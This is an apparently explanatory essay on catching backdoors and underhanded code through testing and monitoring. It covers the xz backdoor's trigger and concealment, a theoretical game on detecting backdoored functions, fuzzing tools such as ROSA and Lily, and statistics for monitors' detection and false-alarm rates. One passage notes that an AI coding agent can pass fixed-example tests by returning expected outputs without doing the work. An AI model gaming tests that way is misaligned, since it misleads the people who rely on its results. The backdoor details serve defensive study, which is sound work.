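Testing the leap-year function on 2023 and 2024 takes both branches and gives two correct answers. The function is still wrong for 1900 and 2100 because it lacks the rule about multiples of 100, and a coverage report can't list a branch that isn't in the code. Since 1900 follows the same path as 2024, a coverage-guided fuzzer wouldn't save it as a new kind of input, and symbolic execution doesn't help by itself either. About 400 years drawn at random, with replacement, from a 400-year cycle would have a 95% chance of including one the function gets wrong, so random testing can do better here than stopping at full coverage.

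Tests with full coverage can also miss the bug in Jon Szymaniak's 2013 contest entry, which is triggered when two numbers have no 1 bits in common. Ordinary tests can make the condition both true and false without using such a pair. Two random 32-bit numbers have no common 1 bits with probability (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000. For 8-bit numbers the probability is (3/4)⁸, or about one in ten, so a tester who happened to use small numbers would find the bug almost at once.

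### The xz backdoor

In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released a version of the compression package xz that contained a backdoor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how the attacker had contributed useful work for over two years and gained control of the project's releases. The backdoor targeted sshd, the server program that handles remote logins on most Linux machines. sshd does not itself use xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loads xz's library.

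The trigger is a login attempt with a specially prepared public key. Patrakov (2024), replying on the mailing list where the backdoor was first announced, passed on an early analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The backdoor replaces a function that sshd uses to check keys, and the replacement does the following:

1. It extracts data from the visitor's key and checks the format.
2. It decrypts the data with a fixed key.
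3. It checks a digital signature using the attacker's public key, which is stored in the backdoor.
4. If the signature is valid, it runs the command in the data. Otherwise, it lets sshd continue normally.

Only the holder of a private key can feasibly calculate a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The xz backdoor contains only the public key. The signature it checks also covers the server's identifying key, so someone who recorded a successful attack could not replay it against another server.

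A fuzzer could probably get past the format check. According to Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, part of this check multiplies two numbers from the data, adds a third, and requires a result from 0 to 3. The signature is harder to get past because the public key does not reveal a valid signature, and a nearly correct one gets the fuzzer no further than a random one. Symbolic execution could derive the conditions that a valid signature must satisfy, but solving them would amount to forging the signature. This is why Kokkonis and colleagues concluded that no fuzzer could trigger the backdoor in a reasonable time.

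Many test setups would not have contained an active backdoor. Freund (2024) lists some of the conditions in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the attack public. The malicious build script ran only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit Linux PCs, and the resulting code checked the program's name and environment before doing anything. Most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, so a monitor that read only the source code would have missed it too. Jia Tan had also changed xz's settings on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, to turn off a feature that the backdoor later used. The *Timeline* says this change could have been innocent on its own.

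Andres Freund discovered the xz backdoor without triggering it. He was running small performance tests and wanted the machine to be as idle as possible, but the sshd processes were using a surprising amount of processor time even though they were only rejecting logins with wrong usernames. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, pointed to unnamed code in the xz library. Freund then remembered an odd warning a few weeks earlier from valgrind, a tool that checks for memory errors. Posting on LWN as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he corrected the popular story that he had noticed a slow login.

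The backdoor had slowed failed logins from 0.299 to 0.807 seconds. The delay came from searching sshd's memory for the function to replace, which the backdoor did whether or not the visitor had the attacker's key. Freund reported the problem privately on 28 March 2024 and publicly the next day, about five weeks after the release. By his account, the discovery "required a lot of coincidences", and a more efficient memory search might have prevented it.

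### A game between attacker and defender

The signature check in xz stops people from finding the trigger, but they can still read the code and see that it checks a signature and runs a command. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked more generally when a defender can recognise a trigger at all. They had machine-learning models in mind, but their mathematics covers any function that takes a string of *n* bits and returns 0 or 1.

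They define a game for a class of functions, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from the class and a distribution *D* of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on *x*\* and may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
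4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on as many inputs from *D* as time allows. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

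The defender's task is easier than the tester's, because the defender is given a suspicious input instead of having to search for one. Anyone who could reliably find the trigger could win the game by checking whether the given input matched it. So if the defender cannot win, a tester cannot reliably find the trigger.

The trigger must be chosen at random, after the attacker has chosen *f*. Christiano and colleagues show why with functions that return 1 for exactly one input and 0 for the rest. If the attacker could see the trigger *x*\* first, they could choose an *f* that returns 1 only for *x*\*, and an *f*\* that returns 1 only for some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would then almost always see a function that returns 1 for a single input, along with a different input for which it returns 0. The defender could do no better than guess whether the function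 was backdoored.

### VC dimension

Whether a defender with unlimited computing time can win depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that return 1 if a number is at least some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either a 0 or a 1, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. A more flexible class has a higher VC dimension.

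Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension *d*, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. If ε is around 1/*d* or larger, the attacker may have enough room to change one answer without making the function look unusual for its class.

The defender wins by predicting what the honest function would return on the suspicious input. The defender runs the given function on a random sample small enough that it probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, then uses a learning algorithm to make the prediction from that sample. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the given function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

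Suppose a class contains every yes-or-no function that 10,000 bits of code can describe. The class has at most 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ members, so its VC dimension is at most 10,000. If the backdoor affects one input in 4.3 billion, *d*ε is about 0.000002, and the theorem, with the constants from its proof, implies that the defender loses at most about once in 29,000 games. But the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, so the strategy is usually impractical.

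### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can win in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* and 1/δ. The backdoor must again be rare enough. They show that a class is efficiently defendable if an algorithm can efficiently learn its functions from examples.

Some classes of functions allow a much faster defence, in which the defender reads the function's structure. A decision tree, for example, tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth 30 receives one input in 2³⁰. The defender follows the suspicious input through the tree and reports a backdoor if the leaf it reaches is too deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than one chance in a million of reaching depth 30 or more,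 so false alarms are rare. The tree may contain many legitimate special cases, but the defender only has to judge whether this input is one of them.

Checking for rare events does not work as simply for other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a counterexample in Boolean formulas, which combine bits using AND and OR. With four bits, writing AND as multiplication and OR as ∨, the two formulas are

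*f* = *x*₄*x*₃

*f*\* = ((*x*₁ ∨ *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ ∨ *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃

The two formulas differ only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. The same construction leaves a single trigger for any number of bits, which for 40 bits is one input in about a trillion. Yet every AND and OR in *f*\* receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor looking for a rarely used part would find none. Multiplying out the brackets exposes the rare term *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which suggests that a monitor might do better by rewriting the formula first.

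Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT operations in which the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The first tool is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The second is indistinguishability obfuscation, an efficient way of rewriting circuits without changing what they do. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

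In the proof, the attacker's honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output for every other input but reveals nothing about the output for the trigger. The attacker then builds and obfuscates a circuit that returns a stored wrong answer for the trigger and uses the punctured key for every other input.

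The proof that the defender cannot detect the change uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key but stores the correct bit. This circuit behaves exactly like the honest function, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart once they are obfuscated. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored bit. The correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, so the defender cannot tell whether the stored bit is right or wrong. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than a coin toss, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

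### What this means for readable source

The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every polynomial-size circuit, but it leaves open whether backdoors in ordinary readable programs can be detected. The proof relies on an honest function that is itself obfuscated and full of cryptography, and a tester who had asked for a vote counter could reject such a program without deciding whether it had a backdoor. The defender in the game also has no specification of what the function should do, whereas a tester usually has one.

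The theorem also doesn't show that readable code is safe. Decision trees are defendable when all inputs are equally likely, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of circuits with only a few layers of operations. "Readable" has no mathematical definition that would tell us which class ordinary source code belongs to. Their proofs that some classes are defendable also require a randomly chosen trigger, while a real attacker can pick whichever date, password or username is easiest to hide.

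## Recognising that a program has misbehaved

An input that triggers a backdoor is useful only if the test detects the effect. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) scores these two steps separately. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. A test that calls the backdoored `wait4` with the right flags but checks only the return value triggers the backdoor without detecting it.

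A test's oracle is the rule for deciding whether the program has misbehaved. Good oracles are hard to find, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. For example, a fuzzer may generate millions of inputs, and nobody has written down the correct output for each one.

Fuzzers usually detect misbehaviour by looking for crashes, sometimes with the help of AddressSanitizer. But Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a well-made backdoor does not crash, so an ordinary fuzzer can run one without reporting it. Crash detection also misses many accidental bugs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported 180 bugs in ten widely used programs, including compilers and databases. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results. The tests were designed to find wrong results, so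 the split doesn't show how common each kind is in general.

### ROSA: comparing similar inputs

The ROSA tool examines a program's system calls, which are the requests it must make to the operating system to do things like open a file, send data over a network or start another program. The tool is based on the assumption that similar inputs should lead to similar system calls.

In the backdoored `sudo`, for example, a wrong password should produce an error message, and a correct one should make `sudo` run the user's command. The password `let_me_in` is wrong for almost every user, but it still makes `sudo` run the command. A tester could find it by comparing the system calls that follow one wrong password with those that follow many other wrong passwords.

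That requires knowing which inputs ought to behave alike, and a large program has too many groups of them to list by hand. ROSA estimates the groups from the control-flow graph:

1. It fuzzes the program briefly, for one minute in the main experiments, and saves inputs that cover different combinations of edges in the graph.
2. It fuzzes the program again for much longer. For each new input, it finds the saved input that covers the most similar set of edges.
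3. It compares the types of system call that the two inputs cause, and reports the new input if they differ.

Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has four edges and can make three types of system call:

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 | `read` | `kill` | `open` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Saved input A | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
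| Saved input B | no | yes | no | no | | | |

The distance between two inputs is the number of edges that only one of them covers. The new input differs from A on edges 2 and 4, a distance of 2, and from B on edges 1, 3 and 4, a distance of 3. ROSA therefore compares the new input's system calls only with A's. The program calls `read` on the new input but not on A, so the distance between their system calls is 1. ROSA reports any distance above zero. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its system calls differed from both A's and B's.

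Someone has to check each report, because the new input may have reached a legitimate feature that the first minute of fuzzing missed. They run both inputs and look at the calls that differ. For the backdoor in ProFTPD, a file server, the input contained the odd command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ`, and the calls that differed switched the process to root and started a shell. Checking a report took about two minutes on average.

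If the first stage is too short, ROSA saves too few legitimate behaviours and raises more false alarms, but if it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and save it as normal behaviour. This happened in about 6% of runs with the one-minute setting, but it never prevented detection, because other inputs still exposed the backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues tried settings from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and 72% of runs succeeded even with the worst setting.

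### ROSA's results

The fuzzer triggered the backdoor in 156 of the 180 eight-hour ROSARUM runs, and ROSA recognised it every time. The other 24 runs failed because the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor. The backdoor in the Belkin router program was the only one that ROSA could not find without specialised starting inputs.

Successful runs took an hour and a half on average to find the backdoor. A person then had to inspect an average of seven inputs, ranging from one for `sudo` to 26 for the database SQLite. These inspection counts are estimates of how many reports someone would have to pick at random for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor, or to rule one out if the run had failed. STRINGER found only four of the 17 backdoors and left far more to inspect.

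### Lily: comparing two versions

A project that checks every change to its code can't wait hours for a result or have someone inspect seven inputs each time. For such projects, Kokkonis and colleagues built a second tool, Lily, which compares a new version of a program with the previous one.

Lily records the set of system-call types that each input causes. It first runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions, to learn which sets are normal for it. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and flags an input that meets two conditions:

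- The input causes a set of system calls that none of the saved inputs caused in the new version.
- The old version does not make the same set of calls when given that input.

The first condition excuses a change that affects the program's normal behaviour, such as an update that makes it write a log file on every run. The second excuses rare behaviour that was there before. Kokkonis and colleagues measured how often each condition alone would have flagged legitimate changes, using 20 trials for each of 432 commits (individual changes) and 50 releases:

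| Lily flags behaviour that is | Trials on safe commits with a false alarm | Trials on safe releases with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| New since the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

New behaviour is common in releases because each combines many changes, so it is weak evidence of a backdoor. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from the sound library libsndfile.

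With both conditions in place, Lily's detection rates were 90% on commits and 83% on releases. Three programs account for 143 of the 172 misses on releases. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute their low rates to immature harnesses in old releases. A harness is the code that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the program, and a poor one leaves much of the program untested.

Lily also shows reviewers where to look. The vsFTPd release with the `:)` backdoor differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily's report narrowed these to seven lines in one file, which open a network connection and attach a shell to it.

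Without an earlier version that the tester trusts, ROSA is the more suitable of the two.

### When the only effect is a wrong answer

A vote counter reads a list of votes and prints four totals. A correct version and a rigged version both make a system call to read the votes and another to write the totals. ROSA and Lily record the type of each call but not the numbers written, so a miscount and a correct count produce the same record. A function that only calculates and returns a number may make no system calls.

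Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor must make system calls, because a program cannot affect anything outside itself without them. That is a reasonable assumption about an attacker who wants a shell or a stolen file, but it does not help when the harm lies in the program's answer. A program that accepts a fake warhead in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest does its damage through an ordinary result, and so does a backdoor triggered by rare inputs in the solution to a programming problem.

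For these programs, the oracle has to judge the output. Naziri and colleagues write the general requirement as

for every input *x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the program's output, pre(*x*) means that *x* is a valid input, and *P* is the condition that a correct output must satisfy. *P* may require the output to equal a reference program's answer, to have a certain property, or to be related in a known way to the output for another input.

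### Comparison with a reference solution

A tester who has a second program for the same task can run both on the same inputs and compare their outputs. This is called differential testing, and it can expose any kind of wrong answer, including kinds the tester never thought of. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study compared the text-replacement function of ArangoDB, a database, with Python's. When the text to search was empty, Python correctly returned an empty text, but ArangoDB returned no value and a warning. ArangoDB's developers merged a fix the day after they confirmed the bug.

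Comparing a program with a second one can reveal misbehaviour even if the second isn't known to be correct. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave the same certificates and login tokens to 47 cryptographic libraries and looked for any that some libraries accepted and others rejected. This exposed two severe flaws in wolfSSL, a widely used security library.

A disagreement can also come from an unclear specification. In 2018, the library node-jose accepted login tokens that contained the key needed to verify them, which let attackers forge tokens with their own keys. The standard allowed tokens to include keys, and the library's developers had assumed that each application would decide which ones to trust. Villa and colleagues therefore have an AI agent sort the disagreements, and people review those that look like flaws or ambiguities.

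Exact comparison of outputs works only if each input has one right answer. If the task is to find any shortest route through a maze, two correct programs may return different routes. The tester can instead check that each route is valid and compare their lengths. Programs that use floating-point arithmetic may need a small tolerance, but this can hide a small deliberate error.

The reference program can also be wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?*, a 2026 study of tests for AI-written code, notes that a defect in the reference solution could make a correct program look faulty or a faulty one look correct. Someone who investigates a false alarm will discover the mistake, but if both programs contain the same mistake, the test passes and nobody investigates.

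### Mistakes that two programs share

Language models have made it easy to produce several programs for one task. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) uses differential testing to choose among them, treating each as an independent attempt at the same specification, although there is good evidence that their mistakes are far from independent.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 language models. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is

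*F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five of the same 30, they should share one failure on average if their failures are independent. Sharing four is about 3.6 standard deviations above that average, which is unlikely to be chance.

In the experiment, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Knight and Leveson had found the same problem decades earlier in programs that people wrote independently. Some tests are harder than others, so even unconnected programmers tend to fail the same ones. Whatever the cause, the comparison misses a wrong answer that both programs share.

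Using more programs helped only a little. A single solution passed every test 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Most of the 12 models were small or old, so current ones should make fewer mistakes. But the stronger models in the study still tended to repeat their own mistakes, though they shared fewer with other models.

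Comparing a program with a reference will not reveal a fault that both share. A backdoor that responds to one arbitrary number is unlikely to match an honest mistake in the reference, but underhanded code is more likely to, because it often imitates common mistakes. For example, if the program and the reference both lack the rule that most century years are not leap years, they will agree that February 1900 had 29 days.

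### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

The expected answers in a test can contain the same mistakes as the program. Konstantinou and colleagues collected faulty AI-written solutions to programming tasks and asked five language models to write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code.

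The weaker tests ran about as much of the code as the others, with both sets covering more than 95% of the lines on average for every model. The tests written from the description detected more faults than the others, even though they often triggered fewer. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly, but this pattern suggests that seeing the faulty code led the models to write its wrong answers into the tests as the expected ones.

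A tester should write the expected answers from the specification before reading the program. If an AI model writes them instead, its tests may catch only the kinds of mistakes that models make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that errors in AI-written code cluster while human errors are more varied, and that AI-written tests often missed bugs in human-written code. Such tests may also miss the bugs in contest entries, which are written by people who chose the bugs deliberately.

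### Required properties

A tester without a reference program can check properties that every correct output must have. Property-based testing checks these properties on randomly generated valid inputs, which also prevents the program's author from memorising the answers. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that an AI coding agent can pass tests with fixed examples by returning the expected outputs without implementing the required behaviour.

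Checking one property is rarely enough. A sorting function must return its items in order, but a faulty one can do that and still lose some of them. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that drops duplicates of the item it uses to divide the list. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3, which is in order. Checking a second property, that the output contains the same items as the input, exposes the bug.

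Jing and colleagues measured how well AI agents write such tests. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, designing each bug so that the library's own tests still passed and generic random inputs almost never triggered it. The agents had to work out from the documentation which properties to check and which inputs to try. When told to use property-based testing, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs and the worst found 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% this way, but only 39.3% when asked simply to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug.

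These results are among the closest available to a test on rare-input backdoors, but they probably overstate how often such backdoors would be detected. Every planted bug broke a documented rule, and a suitable generator could trigger it within 200 inputs. A backdoor's author has no reason to choose a trigger that is so easy to hit. Even with these bugs, many of the misses that Jing and colleagues examined came from generators that never produced the triggering values or deliberately discarded them.

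Property tests also raise false alarms when the tester misunderstands what the program is supposed to do. Naziri and colleagues used a tool from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an AI agent that reads a program's documentation and code and writes the tests. They examined 30 of the resulting test failures and judged only nine to be real bugs.

The test must also examine the right part of the output. John Meacham's 2008 contest program leaks information about the original image through the file, but the blacked-out area displays correctly, so a test that compares displayed brightness misses the leak. A test would find it by requiring the blacked-out part of the file to be identical whatever image was there before.

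### Relations between outputs

To check that requirement, a tester compares two runs of the same program and doesn't need to know the correct output of either. This is metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example that changing a number's sign should not change its square. ROSA's rule that similar inputs should cause similar system calls is another example.

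*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies the idea to AI-written optimization models, which describe a planning problem so that a solver can find the best plan. For instance, increasing a budget should never make the best plan worse. If it does, the model must be wrong, even if nobody knows what the best plan is.

Li and Hai tested a set of these relations on 326 correct models and on copies with errors inserted. The relations flagged none of the correct models and 56.1% of the main kinds of error. An earlier method, which flags a model if changing a number has too little effect, flagged 54.9% of the correct models. Li and Hai's relations avoid such false alarms because they follow from mathematical theorems, but this guarantee depends on knowing what each number in the problem means. When a language model had to work that out from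 the text, its misreadings caused some alarms.

Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors. If a model multiplies every cost by the same positive number, all the relations still hold, though this error is harmless because the best plan stays the same. Other undetected errors are harmful, such as a missing limit that does not affect any of the plans the tests examine.

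### A vote counter under each check

Jared Sohn's entry in the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest counts every vote for Nader under Other. Suppose the input is `KKBNNN`, with two votes for Kerry, one for Bush and three for Nader. Sohn's program should print these totals:

| Input | Program | Kerry | Bush | Nader | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `KKBNNN` | Correct counter | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| `KKBNNN` | Sohn's entry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
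| `NNBKKK` | Sohn's entry | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Comparing Sohn's program with `vote.c`, the contest's correct counter, exposes the error on any input with a vote for Nader. Sohn's program passes the natural check that the four totals add up to the number of votes, since 2 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 6. It also passes a check that shuffling the votes leaves the totals unchanged, because the error does not depend on the order of the votes.

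Swapping the candidates works better. The second input, `NNBKKK`, replaces each K with N and each N with K, so the totals for Kerry and Nader should change places. Sohn's program first gave Kerry 2 and Nader 0, so it should now give Kerry 0 and Nader 2. Instead it gives Kerry 3 and Nader 0, so a tester can tell that something is wrong without counting the votes. The swap could still miss an error that affected all candidates equally, such as doubling every total, but checking the sum would expose that.

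Wheeler's own entry, which miscounts only on election day, needs a different relation. The tester can count the same votes with the computer's clock set to different days and check that the totals match. Setting the clock to each day of 2004 would take 366 runs, including one on election day.

Testing with a relation does not make a rare trigger much easier to hit. If a share *p* of ordinary test inputs triggers a backdoor and both inputs in a pair come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one triggers it is at most 2*p*, and the pair takes two runs. A fuzzer can improve those odds by searching for unusual inputs, and the tester can then apply the reference, properties and relations to every input the fuzzer saves.

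## Working out what fraction was caught

For each of the 40 vote counters from the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest, Wheeler recorded which checks would catch it and whether it miscounts on any day or only on election day. A tester can use these records to estimate how many of the counters would get past both a structural monitor and a set of ordinary tests.

### The vote counters under two kinds of check

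Wheeler's countermeasures catch 28 entries if we exclude AddressSanitizer, which runs the program. Good ordinary tests should expose the 31 entries that miscount regardless of the date. Exposing the other nine requires a test on the right date or one that runs every part of the program.

| | Ordinary tests would expose it | Only date-specific or full-coverage tests would | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
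| Source checks catch it | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Source checks miss it | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

Together, the source checks and ordinary tests would stop 37 of the 40. Of the other three, AddressSanitizer should catch Matthew Eastman's, a reader would question Jamie Strachan's scrambled shell script, and full test coverage would easily expose the duplicate counting code in one of Wheeler's own.

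Only 15 of the source catches, those by gcc, come from running a tool. The other 13 are Wheeler's judgements. The columns follow the contest's division into date-specific programs and the rest, and Wheeler does not report running a test suite on the programs. If gcc's warnings were the only source check, that check would catch 13 entries in the first column and two in the second, and seven entries would get past both stages instead of three.

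Kenneth Davis's entry could also move to another column, because it counted correctly when Wheeler ran it and ordinary tests might pass it.

Three innocent-looking entries, by Jared Sohn, Robert Seace and Matthew Russotto, escaped all of Wheeler's countermeasures. They miscount on any day, so ordinary tests should expose them, and they are not the three entries that get past both stages. Only Eastman's entry would get past the source checks, ordinary tests and a suspicious reader.

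### How much 40 programs can show

A different 40 programs would have given a different count, and a confidence interval estimates how far the result could be off for that reason. If testers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *k* catches among *n* samples, *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives it as

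[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result for the vote counters | Count | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five countermeasures catch it | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| The four source checks catch it | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| gcc gave a relevant warning | 15 of 40 | 38% | 24% to 53% |
| The countermeasures catch it, among entries outside the five common kinds of trick | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |
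| It passes all five countermeasures and looks innocent | 3 of 40 | 8% | 3% to 20% |

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −1% to 16% for the last row, which includes impossible negative rates. If a monitor catches nothing, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few samples the tester tried. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations to compare the methods. Even with 100 samples, 95% intervals from the familiar formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to the intended 95%.

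Both formulas assume independent samples, but the vote counters are related. Jasvir Nagra adapted Paul Parkanzky's program, for example, and the same gcc warning catches both. Seven entries rely on confusable characters, and a single naming rule deals with them all. The 40 programs therefore carry less information than 40 unrelated ones, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

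A confidence interval around the fraction caught doesn't correct for errors in judging whether a rule would have caught an entry, or for the fact that Wheeler chose the countermeasures after seeing the samples.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose that a monitor with a 75% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 programs, 100 of them backdoored:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
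|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Honest | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 75 of the 273 flagged programs, or 27%, have a backdoor. In general, if a share *b* of programs is backdoored, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The share of flags that are correct depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Detecting every backdoor would raise that share from 27% to 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 43%, even though the monitor would still miss a quarter of the backdoors.

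People tend to overlook how rare the thing they are looking for is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works out the consequences for systems that search computer logs for break-ins. In its example, 20 log records in a million come from an intrusion. If a detector catches all of them and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson cites research on power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

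The same effect can make a detector look much better in a study than it would in use. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* tested tools on a set of JavaScript packages, 47% of which were malicious. GuardDog, a rule-based tool, detected 90% of the malicious packages, and 97% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1% of packages were malicious, about 27% of its flags would be correct. GuardDog might do somewhat better in practice, because the benign packages in the study were popular, and popular packages tend to set off more false alarms.

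Malicious packages are rarer still on PyPI, the Python package index. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that its developers tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and ran on 91,949 packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. At a 2% rate, it would have raised about 50 false alarms a day. The developers accepted a 10% rate for a company that used only 1,596 packages, because that meant just over one false alarm a day.

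Field trials usually measure what share of a monitor's flags are correct, but not its detection rate, the share of malicious code it flags. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 new PyPI packages and flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113. Those results don't show how many of the other 64,204 packages were malicious. Testing a monitor on planted or known backdoors can measure its detection rate, provided the samples resemble the ones it will meet in use.

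Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest programs. If a monitor flags none of 40, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to about 9%. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester needs roughly 380 honest programs with no false alarms. Honest programs are much easier to collect than disguised ones, so there is little reason to use only a few.

### Backdoors that both stages miss

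Adding a second stage reduces the number of missed backdoors, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the two stages miss the same ones. Suppose the monitor misses 25% of disguised programs and a set of tests misses 17%. If their errors are independent, both stages miss the same 0.25 × 0.17, or about 4%, of programs. If the monitor also misses every program that the tests miss, both stages miss the same 17%. If they have no misses in common, together they catch every program.

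The separate rates can't distinguish these cases. A tester has to run both stages on the same samples and see how the second does on the programs that got past the first. Source checks miss 12 of the 40 vote counters, and ordinary tests miss three of those 12, so the share that both miss is

12/40 × 3/12 = 3/40

If the source checks and the tests made independent errors, both would have missed 12 × 9/40 = 2.7 entries on average. The tests missed three of the 12, so the vote counters give no sign that entries which pass the source checks are also harder to catch by testing. But the Wilson interval for that miss rate runs from 9% to 53%, so a strong connection could easily go unnoticed.

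A larger comparison exists for accidental bugs. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, ran five static analysers and 13 fuzzers on 112 known bugs in seven open-source programs:

| | At least one fuzzer found it | No fuzzer found it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one static analyser found it | 10 | 30 |
| No static analyser found it | 33 | 39 |

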